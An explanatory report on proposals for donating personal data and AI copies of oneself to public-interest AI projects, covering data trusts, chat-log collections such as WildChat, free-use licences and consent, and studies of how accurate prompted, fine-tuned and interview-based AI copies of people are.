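# Donating personal data and AI copies to public-interest AI: licences, consent, control and accountability

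## What is being proposed, and what would people contribute?

In data donation, people voluntarily give data about themselves, or data they created, for a purpose that serves others. Researchers already use the term for data given to academic research. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, for example, recommends that AI companies make it easier for users to donate their data so that academics can study how people use generative AI. A more ambitious idea is to donate material for building public-interest AI, meaning AI that a non-profit, a university or a public body builds for a stated public purpose. Contributors might give health records, conversations or even an AI copy, which is an AI system built to answer or act as one particular person would (the term implies nothing about consciousness). In some versions, they would get free or cheaper use of the finished system in return.

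### Two designs

In 2025, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at Texas Law, proposed a system of "Data Donors" in *A New Paradigm for Fueling AI for the Public Good*, published in The Regulatory Review. Frazier models it on blood donation, which helps the community but may do nothing for the donor. The article imagines an email from a fictional American Data Collective, thanking a donor whose workout data has gone to a start-up designing shoes for disabled athletes and then to a university research cluster.

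In this scheme, people would consent in advance to share particular fields of data, with names removed or replaced by pseudonyms. Travel patterns could go to urban planners, genomic sequences to medical researchers, and purchasing habits to people working on economic policy. Before receiving any data, recipients would be vetted for technical competence, ethics, data security and a demonstrable commitment to the public good. Frazier does not settle who would do the vetting but suggests oversight bodies that include ethicists, lawyers and citizens. Donors could receive discounted or free use of the tools they helped to create. More speculatively, they might get tiny ownership stakes or "data dividends". The recipients include start-ups as well as non-profits and universities, so the scheme extends beyond public-interest AI in the strict sense.

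Donating data is only partly like donating blood. A hospital can use a unit of blood only once, but any number of projects can use the same heart-rate log, which makes data a more generous gift and one that is much harder to take back. A donated genome also reveals much more about the donor's sister than a pint of blood does.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue that AI companies have already taken what the public wrote, drew and coded, while the public has no say in the result and no share of the proceeds. They propose a national data trust, a legal body whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would itself scrape the internet, add ratings and example answers from paid annotators, and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The money would go into common funds, one of which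 might support artists, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs does.

Private data, such as email held by a large platform, is harder for the trust to obtain. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could invite users to transfer their data, or the government could order the transfer. They expect that inertia might keep the number of volunteers low, while a transfer ordered by the government would no longer be a donation. The trust would also have to stop developers from secretly using other data. One idea is to plant secret signatures in the training data, so that a model trained on it would give an identifiable answer to a secret question. They concede that it is unclear whether any method would meet all their requirements.

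The two designs differ on who holds the data and who pays. Frazier assumes that useful data is held by individuals, or in apps that individuals can direct, and that it should go to many small recipients. No payment is required, but a recipient that promises free use must still cover the cost of running the tool, and Frazier does not explain how. Chan and colleagues assume that the important data is already public or on company servers. They want one public gatekeeper, with commercial developers paying and the public benefiting as a group.

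They also observe that one person who threatens to withhold data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points hardly change the finished model. If that is right, it is hard to say how much access one person's contribution has earned.

Frazier and Wei's *Beyond Big Tech* (2025) favours a related scheme, in which American states would run data commons that smaller organisations could use to build tools for education and health care. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a commercial scheme, run by the company Verb, that lets consumers sell their data.

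Licensing both one's personal data and an AI copy of oneself in return for use of the resulting system is still mainly a proposal. No standard licence covering both appears to be in use. People have tried a narrower exchange, in which users get free access to existing chatbots in return for the transcripts.

The best documented case is WildChat, a dataset now hosted by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put two free chatbots online, both running on OpenAI's models. Users had to accept an agreement on data collection and sharing, then confirm a second message, before they could chat. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes a later release that runs to July 2025.

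The French government runs a similar service, compar:IA, which lets anyone put a question to two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better answer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 104 models were available in February 2026, free and without an account. Users first tick a box consenting to reuse of their data.

In both cases contributors get immediate access to a model that somebody else has already built, whereas Frazier's donors would wait for a tool that their data might help to create. A third service, Public AI, from the American non-profit Metagov, does not require people to contribute data in exchange for access. Under its *Terms and Privacy*, anyone aged 18 or over can use the chatbot, and publishing a conversation for others to reuse is a separate choice.

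### How data enter a model

What a contributor risks depends on what happens to the data, and a toy example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) shows the principle. Suppose a firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget with the formula

sales = a × advertising + b.

It starts with a guess, say a = 2 and b = 5,000. It compares the predictions with past figures and adjusts the two numbers until the errors shrink, perhaps ending at a = 50 and b = 7,500. The past figures are the training examples. The two numbers are the weights, which training sets and which determine a model's behaviour.

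A language model works on the same principle with billions of weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. If a training text begins "There are few people", training nudges the weights so that "people" becomes a little more probable after "There are few". Over a text of n tokens, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

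L = −Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1), summed over t.

Each term is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. Developers repeat the adjustment over a very large number of examples. A donated paragraph therefore shifts many weights slightly, and those shifts are mixed with the shifts from everyone else's paragraphs.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a general model. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by continuing the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. Text in a prompt does not change the weights. The model processes it while answering, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference. Some AI copies are made by fine-tuning and others by prompting. If a contributor's life story is in a prompt, the operator can delete the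 file and the model will not use it in the next answer, but if the operator fine-tuned a model on the story, deleting the file leaves the weights unchanged.

A trained model's weights hold patterns, and there is usually no entry for each contributor that someone could look up. Most of these patterns are general, but some are so specific that they amount to the original text, and the right prompt can then bring it out more or less word for word. Engineers call this memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Those are averages, and they depend on the model, the dataset and the method of extraction.

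An average memorisation rate is also little reassurance to an individual donor, because the risk varies between records. The Copyright Office lists several factors that affect memorisation, including duplicates, repeated training on the same example, and whether an example is unusual. Unusualness matters a lot for donation because a patient with a rare disease may have the most valuable record in the collection and also the one most likely to be memorised.

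### What people could give

Records are the simplest case. Frazier's example is the log from a fitness watch, which a donor could direct to a non-profit institute working on heart disease. One log is almost useless to the institute, but a hundred thousand might show a pattern. The main danger is that somebody identifies the person behind a nameless record. More detailed records are more useful, but they also make this easier.

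Conversations with a chatbot are richer and less guarded. They show what users ask, how they phrase it, and where the answers fell short. Developers can use them directly for fine-tuning, but they can contain anything. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which examines personal disclosures in WildChat, suggests that the free service may have attracted people with more sensitive or disallowed requests. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two automatic filters flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic, most of them sexual.

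Removing private information from conversations is difficult. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the WildChat team used software to mask names, phone numbers and similar details, then removed more information after other researchers notified them. Instead of masking details, the French service drops any conversation in which its filter detects personal data, which removes about 5% of the collection. This is safer, but it probably discards some of the most informative conversations, since people who want useful advice about their health or debts have to describe them.

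Mozilla's Common Voice project collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which help developers build speech recognition for languages and accents that commercial products serve badly. The content is harmless because the volunteers did not write the sentences, but the sound is sensitive because software can imitate a voice from a sample. A person whose voice has leaked cannot change it as they could a password.

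The privacy risk can be even lower for written work, because an essay that has already been published reveals nothing new. Unpublished letters and diaries carry a privacy risk similar to that of conversations. An author who puts a published essay under an open licence makes it available to collections like the Common Pile, a large body of openly licensed and public-domain text for training language models. Recent writing has some extra value here, because freely usable older books can leave a model weaker on modern language. Writers of published work are more likely to worry about the economic risk that a model trained on their work may compete with it.

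An AI copy combines all of these. One type, the sideload, is a long written description of a person that a language model uses to answer as that person would. It may draw on diaries, messages and interviews, and the person corrects it along the way. Unlike the other contributions, which are fixed when the donor hands them over, a copy keeps producing new statements. Somebody who holds it can ask about the donor's politics or an old quarrel and get a plausible answer that the donor never gave and might deny. A copy might be useful for research that involves questioning many different people. It is much less clear that it would help train a better general model, since its answers come partly from the donor and partly from the underlying language model.

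Risk is lowest for published writing and highest for the AI copy, but it does not rise steadily along the list. Usefulness depends on the project. For example, essays are of little use to a hospital's research group, and step counts are of no use to a speech laboratory.

### Do public projects need the data?

Frazier's case for donation is that data is scarce for small, public-minded projects. They often can't scrape the web, draw on their own platforms or pay publishers for licences, as large companies can. The essay's evidence is thin, and much of it comes from people Frazier met at an AI summit that Meta held in Austin. One telling example, though, is OMNY Health, a company in Georgia that holds around 85 million patient records and four billion clinical notes, with identifying details removed. Researchers train medical models on this data, but they have to pay for access.

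The gap is easy to measure for conversations. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent around 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. The French service gathered a little over 600,000 prompts in its first sixteen months, about as many as ChatGPT received every twenty seconds. The gap limits public knowledge as well as training. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) points out that without public collections, outsiders would depend on the companies' own summaries of how people use chatbots, and could not check them.

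*Data Flywheels and Public AI* (Vincent, 2025) describes a "public AI flywheel", software through which people opt in to contribute data that helps to test and improve public models. The hope is that better models will attract more contributors.

Public projects may not need donors, because much useful text is already public or has already been scraped, and models can now generate training data themselves. Chan and colleagues anticipated this synthetic data in 2023 and acknowledged that it could weaken the data trust they proposed, since a body that controls human data has less leverage when developers need less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift towards synthetic data in the later stages of training. The amount of data may also matter less than it once seemed to. The Copyright Office cites a team at Cornell that trained an image generator on about 70 million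 openly licensed pictures, less than 3% of what a well-known rival used, and claimed comparable results.

The early evidence on donated chats does little to answer the objection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on WildChat and had GPT-4 grade its answers out of ten. It averaged 6.35, while two comparable open models scored 6.26 and 6.13. GPT-3.5, one of the models that had supplied the answers in WildChat, scored 7.94. Some of the benefit probably came from imitating a company's chatbot, which supplied half of each donated conversation. These models are now several generations old, but donated chats still have the same structure. The French service faces a legal version of this difficulty. It publishes its data openly, but others may only analyse the answers from proprietary models, not train on them.

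The better reply is that scraped and synthetic data cover some subjects badly, including languages other than English. Termignon and colleagues note that French made up only 0.16% of the training text of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. That is still about three billion tokens out of two trillion. The shortage is more serious for data that records which answers people prefer, which is scarce and mostly private outside English. It is presumably worse still for languages with far fewer speakers than French.

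Civic questions are another gap in training data. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered Swiss residents' questions about upcoming ballot initiatives, using Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities. They argue that invented questions miss regional concerns and the way Swiss German speakers phrase things, so a model trained on them may give correct but useless answers. This is plausible, but their experiment tested people's willingness to donate data instead. Of 205 participants, 91.7% agreed to donate their anonymised conversations.

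They also mention that developers can use a modest number of real questions as seeds to generate many more, which would make donation matter even in a world of synthetic data. A public project using this method would not have to match ChatGPT's volume, which it could never do. It would need a few thousand good examples from people whom the existing data leaves out. Those examples would be hard to get, because free services do not attract a cross-section of the public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, and Termignon and colleagues suspect that schools are overrepresented in their own data.

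In health, the shortage is mostly one of access, because hospitals and companies like OMNY Health hold the existing records. Donation could help if patients can obtain their own records and pass them on. Projects in other fields may be held back by problems other than a lack of donors. Ayodeji (2025), of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, describes conversations with teams building public datasets. The teams complained about paper forms that someone had to digitise and check line by line, sensors that failed in the heat, government datasets they could not access, and older data whose licence nobody could establish.

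## What can a free-use licence permit, and what can it not?

A free-use licence gives others standing permission to use something without payment, with or without conditions. People can license only the rights they hold, and one donated file may involve several people's rights under several laws.

Suppose Inês, a tenant in Lisbon, asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about damp. She mentions that she has asthma and that her friend Tomás upstairs is three months behind with his rent, and she pastes in the landlord's last email. She dictates part of this, so the chat log includes a recording of her voice. She then gives the log to a non-profit that is building a free advice service for tenants. She licenses it under Attribution, a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that has published standard free-use licences since 2002. Attribution lets anyone reuse a work if they credit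 its author.

| Part of the log | Main protection | Can Inês license it under copyright? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own wording | Her copyright, if the text is original enough | Yes |
| The landlord's email | The landlord's copyright | No |
| The chatbot's replies | Probably no copyright, though the provider's terms may restrict reuse | There is probably nothing to license |
| Her asthma and her address | Data protection law | No |
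| Tomás's rent arrears | Tomás's rights under data protection and privacy law | No |
| Her recorded voice | Data protection and personality rights, plus any rights in the recording or performance | Only rights in the recording or performance |

Copyright protects the way people express things, so it may cover the sentence in which Inês describes her asthma, but it does not cover the fact that she has asthma. It also requires a human author, so *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes AI-generated text as unlikely to qualify.

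The recording is more complicated because, as Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains, its licences cover only copyright and related rights. Related rights include performers' rights, so an actor who reads a poem aloud can license the performance. Dictating a complaint about damp is probably not a performance in the legal sense. The licence also does not settle what control a person has over the use of their voice or likeness, including under newer laws on digital replicas.

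Creative Commons Germany warns developers, in guidance reproduced in open-access.network's *Data and Creative Commons licenses*, that training material can raise data protection, privacy and publicity issues even when its use complies with copyright. These issues arose with MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that included openly licensed photographs of people. According to Open Future's *AI Commons* (2023), the use did not seem to break the licence conditions. It still became a standard example of harm to privacy, because permission to copy a photograph does not determine how the face in it may be used.

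### What Creative Commons terms do in AI training

Creative Commons licences combine four standard terms, and Creative Commons has published a primer on how an AI developer could comply with each. A link to the source of the training dataset could be enough for attribution. The non-commercial term would rule out commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the trained model. The share-alike term would require a developer who publishes a model or outputs based on the material to use the same licence. The no-derivatives term would keep the material out of training.

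Creative Commons warns that developers who follow this advice will probably do more than the law requires. A licence is needed only for uses that the law would otherwise forbid. If copyright law already allows a developer to train on a text, the licence's conditions do not apply.

The law on training AI with copyrighted material varies by country. American developers often rely on fair use, while EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) concludes that if those exceptions take priority over licence terms, developers in the EU can train on Creative Commons material without permission and without accepting share-alike terms. Rights holders can sometimes opt out of the exceptions, and developers then need permission.

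Even when a use needs permission, a licence's attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms take effect only when somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. Only the non-commercial term applies to every use that needs permission.

Creative Commons (2025) therefore advises against choosing a stricter licence to keep AI developers away, because it would not reliably stop them and might stop a volunteer from translating the work. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* explains that Creative Commons reviewed this advice in September 2026 and kept it. The organisation's *CC License Guidance* says that the only guarantee against AI use is not to share the work at all.

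A non-commercial term might even put off the kind of project that Inês wants to help. *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?* describes research by the Open Data Institute and Duke University, based on 15 interviews and a survey. Universities and non-profits commonly reported that they could not tell which of their activities counted as non-commercial. A cautious charity might therefore decide not to use her log, while a company with a good legal department might train on it.

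Creative Commons is trying to offer an option between open sharing and no sharing through a project called CC signals. The first draft, from June 2025, let creators attach up to two of four conditions to a file, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as credit, a contribution to the creator, a contribution to the wider ecosystem, and use only in open-source models. These conditions were preferences that developers could ignore, and commenters on the draft told Creative Commons that preferences without enforcement would not shift power.

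Creative Commons has since changed its plan. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and other collection holders set enforceable conditions on access. Companies that download in bulk might face extra conditions, while public-interest uses would be exempt. Creative Commons held a meeting in Chicago in November 2026 to refine the first version, and its *CC Signals* gives early 2027 as the target for a public test.

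This could help a non-profit that holds thousands of logs, but it would help Inês less. The holder of the collection would choose the conditions, and the exemption would give her no extra say over public-interest projects.

### Can share-alike reach the weights?

Contributors who want a model to stay public might choose a share-alike licence, which requires people to release anything they derive from the material on the same terms. This works well for a translated essay or a corrected dataset, but is much less certain to work for a model's weights.

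The case for extending share-alike to weights rests mainly on memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* treats the extraction of a training text as evidence that the text is encoded in the weights. If that encoding is legally a copy, both making the model and downloading its weights involve copying the work. A developer not covered by a copyright exception would then need the contributor's licence and would have to accept its share-alike condition.

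Most donated sentences change a model's weights only slightly and cannot be recovered from them. Few contributors could check whether a model has memorised their sentences, because the only current way, according to Creative Commons, is to find outputs substantially similar to the original.

The licences also do not settle whether share-alike covers trained models. Share-alike applies to "adapted material", which generally means a modification that needs the rights holder's permission, and the two sides disagree about whether a trained model needs that permission. Szkalej and Senftleben find significant problems with stretching the concept to cover trained models.

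Even a developer who wants to comply may be unable to pass the condition on. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient*, weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, again because they lack a human author. If so, people who download the weights may not need the developer's permission and could disregard any share-alike notice published with them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed whether its standard licences can govern weights.

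Developers can also avoid share-alike by never publishing the model. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes an earlier case of this problem in software. Companies ran share-alike programs on their own servers without distributing them, so they did not have to share their changes. Programmers responded with the Affero GPL, a licence that covers such use. The Creative Commons licences have no equivalent term for a company that trains on share-alike text, keeps the weights private and sells access to a chatbot.

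Share-alike is therefore a weak way to keep a model public, except perhaps where the model has memorised a lot of the licensed text.

A contract is the main alternative. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that rights holders could reserve their copyright and then allow training in exchange for a promise to release the model on share-alike terms. A chain of further contracts could extend the promise to the model's outputs. More simply, the non-profit holding Inês's log could refuse to hand over any data until the recipient signs a contract.

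However, a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. If a university signs one and a student then leaks the dataset to a start-up, the non-profit can sue the university but has no contract with the start-up. Copyright is more useful here because it also applies to people who have signed nothing. If the start-up copies protected text without a licence or an exception, it infringes copyright.

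### Licences that restrict uses or users

Some licences restrict what people may use the material for. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which date from 2018, generally let anyone use a dataset or model for any purpose the licence does not prohibit. Whoever issued the licence is responsible for enforcing it, which is difficult because a company that runs a model on its own computers for covert surveillance leaves little for outsiders to find. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues for better ways to check whether users comply.

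Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, relies more on controlling access. Its licences are named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship, and it grants access according to Māori customs and protocols. The licence for its language-processing service prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text (Kukutai, 2024). Users must sign a binding agreement before getting access. Te Hiku can therefore turn people away before they have the data, whereas the issuer of a RAIL licence usually has to discover misuse afterwards.

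The terms for contributors differ between Te Hiku's products. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload data to Kaituhi, a tool that uses the speech-recognition service, remain guardians of that data and can choose whether to let Te Hiku use it for improvements. With the pronunciation app Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of whatever users share. Te Hiku also describes the licence as a living document that will change. Contributors who trust the organisation may welcome that, but they can't know the later terms in advance.

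African legal researchers developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which sets different terms for users in richer and poorer countries. Okorie and Omino (2025), who led the work, explain why with a story drawn from conversations with African developers. In the story, linguists and a start-up founder build a dataset covering 20 African languages, and their funder releases it with no conditions. A global technology company then turns it into a translation tool that the schools and start-ups behind the dataset cannot afford.

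Under NOODL, users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income pay nothing, but they must credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must meet the same conditions and also provide a benefit before they use the data, such as money, computing power or a role in the project. The dataset's provider decides what benefit to ask for and has to enforce the requirement.

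Commentators disagree about whether NOODL lets users in developing countries sell products based on the data in those countries. Its drafters, Okorie and Omino, write that these users may sell such products only outside developing countries, which would stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a voice assistant in Kenya. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up would need to know which reading is right before it built anything, and the drafters' reading seems odd for a licence intended to help local firms.

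Sorting users by country also produces strange results for public-interest AI. Tarkowski points out that the extra obligations do not apply to China. A German charity would therefore owe a benefit that a large Chinese technology company would not. As of April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in the Kenyan language Dholuo. Tarkowski doubts that communities could enforce the benefit-sharing terms against a company that ignored them.

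*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) narrows the favoured group to Africans. The paper applies the framework to ten hours of isiXhosa speech read aloud by eight paid speakers. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence (attribution, non-commercial, share-alike). Companies need a separate commercial licence from the data partner, which waives the fee for African firms. A firm qualifies if it is registered and based in Africa, or if Africans are its largest shareholders.

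All the fees must go towards recording more speech, so contributors benefit collectively instead of receiving individual royalties. The projected growth looks far too optimistic, though. Rajab and colleagues expect the dataset to grow from ten hours to 893 within a year, funded by monthly income that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and rises by 20% each quarter. That income would total about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough to record fewer than two more hours at the same price.

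Esethu has a clearer basis for enforcement than NOODL because commercial users sign a contract and pay under it. A foreign company could still download the research version and train on it without disclosing this. The data partner would then have to discover the use and show that the company needed permission, as would anyone who releases work under a Creative Commons licence.

### Permanent licences and consent that people can withdraw

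Open licences are normally permanent, so that people can build a textbook or a speech recogniser on the material without the risk that its owner will take it back. The Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, lists irrevocability first among the main features of Creative Commons licences. NOODL is also irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, published by CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that helped to develop the licence.

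Under EU law, people who have consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time, and they cannot give up that right in a licence. If Inês withdraws her consent after three years, her Attribution licence still lets others copy her sentences. But if her consent was the non-profit's only legal ground for using the facts about her health, it must stop using them. Because her sentences contain those facts, the non-profit may no longer be allowed to process text that it has a permanent licence to use.

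Anyone else who has downloaded the log sees a licence with no end date and may never hear that she has withdrawn. The mismatch also affects licences that try to address personal rights. CIPIT explains that NOODL does not license privacy or publicity rights, but the data provider promises not to assert them against people who use the data as the licence allows. That promise can cover only the provider's own rights, and Tomás has made no such promise about his.

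One way to reduce the conflict is to put an open licence only on material that contains no personal data, which is hard with conversations. Another is to keep the log under controlled access and require each recipient to delete it on request. Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay, in *Open Licensing and Data Trust for Personal and Non-Personal Data*, propose a more ambitious scheme, in which one licensing model would cover copyright, personal data and technical data. Communities could limit use to authorised people or groups, and data trusts would monitor what happened to the data. Of these proposals, this one is closest to what Inês needs.

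### Clauses for a contributor licence

The research by the Open Data Institute and Duke University favours standard licences built from modules, with a fixed core and optional terms for different kinds of data. A contributor licence could follow that pattern. The terms on the right are examples for Inês's log and do not come from an existing licence.

| Clause | What it settles | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
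| Purpose | What recipients may do with the data | Train and test tools that advise tenants; no tenant screening, credit scoring or advertising |
| Permitted recipients | Who may have the data | Universities and non-profits on a public list that the holder maintains |
| Models and outputs | What recipients owe once they have trained a model | Free access for tenants, and a test for memorised text before release |
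| Onward transfer | Whether recipients may pass the data on | Only to others on the list who sign the same terms |
| Duration | When the permission ends, and what happens then | Five years or until Inês withdraws; recipients then delete the log and leave it out of later training |
| Breach | Who can act, and what they can demand | The holder can cut off access, require deletion and sue; Inês can act if the holder does not |

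Some of these choices conflict. If the clause on models required recipients to publish the weights, anyone could download them, including the landlords' screening company that the purpose clause excludes. Nobody could take those weights back when the five years ended. Inês would have to choose between keeping the model public and limiting its uses.

The breach clause also needs to suit the data. Under NOODL, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence but regains it by correcting the violation within 30 days. That is reasonable for a missing credit line, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical history. The holder of Inês's log would need the power to cut off a recipient at once.

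None of these clauses can give permission on Tomás's behalf. The non-profit would have to ask him or remove him from the log before sharing it with anyone else.

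## How are AI copies of people made, and how accurate are they?

If Inês also donated an AI copy of herself, what she handed over would depend on how she had made it. She could write a long description of herself for a language model to read, fine-tune a model on her messages, or record an interview and give a model the transcript.

### A long prompt

One of the best documented sideloads is a copy of Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk and digital immortality. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) takes the term "sideload" from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero builds a model of himself to help his son after his own death, and adjusts it until he cannot tell it from the original.

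Turchin starts with a prompt-loader, a set of general instructions that other people can reuse. In it, he asks the language model to act as a superintelligence that models a person. About 30 rules cover how to look up facts, reason before answering, and mark thoughts, actions and surroundings with different brackets. He then adds a name, a place and a situation. The best situation is an ordinary day when a friend calls, because telling the model that the character has just been resurrected tends to produce science-fiction clichés.

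The information about the person is stored in three files. The facts file lists the most predictive facts first. For example, Turchin's age and mother tongue help to predict many of his answers, while the name of his literature teacher matters only if somebody asks for it. He suggests starting with at least 100 facts, and preferably 500. His own facts file also includes a year-by-year biography and descriptions of friends and relatives, and was about 300,000 tokens long by summer 2024.

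The long-term memory file is about 800,000 tokens long and consists mostly of 15 years of diaries. When a file like this is too long for the prompt, software can search it and add only the passages that seem relevant to the question. This is called retrieval. The style file holds chat logs so that the model can imitate his phrasing.

Turchin then corrects the copy. He asks it standard questions about his kindergarten, his friends and particular years, and some random ones. If it gets a fact wrong, he adds facts. If the tone is wrong, he adds another sample of his writing or a rule such as "be less rude". Turchin notes on the project's GitHub page that he can try several versions in a day because these corrections don't change the model's weights.

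After about a month of work, he estimated that the copy got 70% of facts and 20% of his manner right, and had almost no capacity for original insight. He also thought it held about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages of memories he could write down.

These are one man's impressions of 2024 models. He judged their manner himself, with some help from two friends, and tested their insight by asking for an interesting tweet, which was usually banal. He also noticed that people can pick up their own sideload's speaking style, which makes them worse judges of it.

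Turchin's copy was cruder and more aggressive than he is, and it invented vulgar memories. He suspects the model was relying on a stereotype of men of his age and nationality. On hard questions, the copy often stopped imitating him and answered like an ordinary AI assistant, using knowledge he does not have.

### Publishing a copy so that it survives

Turchin put his files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and wrote that he and the sideload had both consented to any experiments. That leaves open whether anyone should rely on such broad consent. He also warns on the GitHub page that he deliberately made some of the facts false, so that nobody can use them as evidence against him. A project that trained on the files could therefore not tell his real memories from the false ones.

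Private copies tend to disappear, which was one reason for publishing. The companion app Replika, for example, originally focused on a chatbot of a dead man, Roman Mazurenko, but later disconnected it. Turchin and Sitelew surveyed 25 projects, including Turchin's own, and found that all six open-source ones survived at least as data. Of the 19 closed ones, only four were verifiably online and open to the public. One more seemed to be running privately, and another two might be rebuildable from published writings. The remaining 12 were already lost or would probably be lost when their creators died.

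The comparison makes the open projects look better than they are. The oldest open project was four years old, and the oldest closed one was 14. Four of the six open projects imitated public figures, such as Benjamin Franklin and Elon Musk, whose words would have survived anyway. The survey also lists no working app for any of the six. Publishing the files seems a good way to preserve them, but someone still has to run the copy.

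### Fine-tuning on a person's messages

Turchin prefers prompts because he can read them, edit them and move them to a newer model. Fine-tuning may capture a person's manner better, but it ties the copy to one model, and each correction requires more training.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, made copies of 12 people from their message histories. They split each history into separate conversations wherever the messages stopped for more than six hours. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce the reply the person had actually sent, given the conversation up to that point. They trained a few added weights instead of changing all the existing ones, which helped the model keep its general ability to hold a conversation.

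They also gave the copies a memory. A language model summarised old conversations, merged related memories and drew out broad themes, such as a few years of quiz competitions. During a chat, the software searched from the themes down to the details and gave the copy at most seven memories.

The researchers then recruited 114 people who knew the originals. After a three-minute text chat, each had to decide whether they had been talking to the person or to an AI.

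| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on the full history, without memory | 42% |
| Model fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

More training data helped a lot, but the memory system barely helped. The comparison with prompting is less fair than it looks because the prompted models saw only one sample of 15 to 38 messages as a guide to style, far less than Turchin supplies. All the models are also now old. Still, the training cost less than five dollars per copy, so anyone with a person's messages could afford it.

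In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a prompted copy much more information. The lead author supplied 434,085 messages from about ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the messages.

Friends and colleagues of the author then chatted with two anonymous participants for up to ten minutes and had to pick the real author. They chose the copy over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the copy in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

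The game is also difficult without AI. When all three players were human, people identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. The players had to discuss topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so a copy could do well with little information about the author's life or opinions.

Wellyanto and colleagues also summarise the Individual Turing Test, in which copies were much more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. Fine-tuning was better at reproducing everyday chat style, while retrieval was better at reproducing opinions and preferences. A public project that wanted to know what Inês thinks about rents would therefore have some reason to use retrieval from her files rather than a model fine-tuned on her messages.

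Message archives, like Inês's chat log, include other people's messages. The lead author had written only 38.9% of his archive, which involved 2,949 other people. He removed names and sensitive conversations, kept the raw messages on his own device, and destroyed the processed archive when the study ended, which he could not have done if he had donated it to an open project.

### Agents built from interviews

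Researchers can make an AI copy of a person from an interview, without years of saved messages. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spoke to an AI interviewer for two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each on average. To question a copy, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate them.

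Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. On average:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85.

The claim that the agents are 85% accurate refers to their normalised accuracy. They gave the wrong answer to almost a third of the questions, although random guessing would have got 73% wrong. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%, so the interview added 14 percentage points. The interview made no significant difference to the average error in economic games, in which participants decided how to share real money.

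Donors may not need to reveal this much. Agents still scored 0.79 when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript, and 0.83 when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary.

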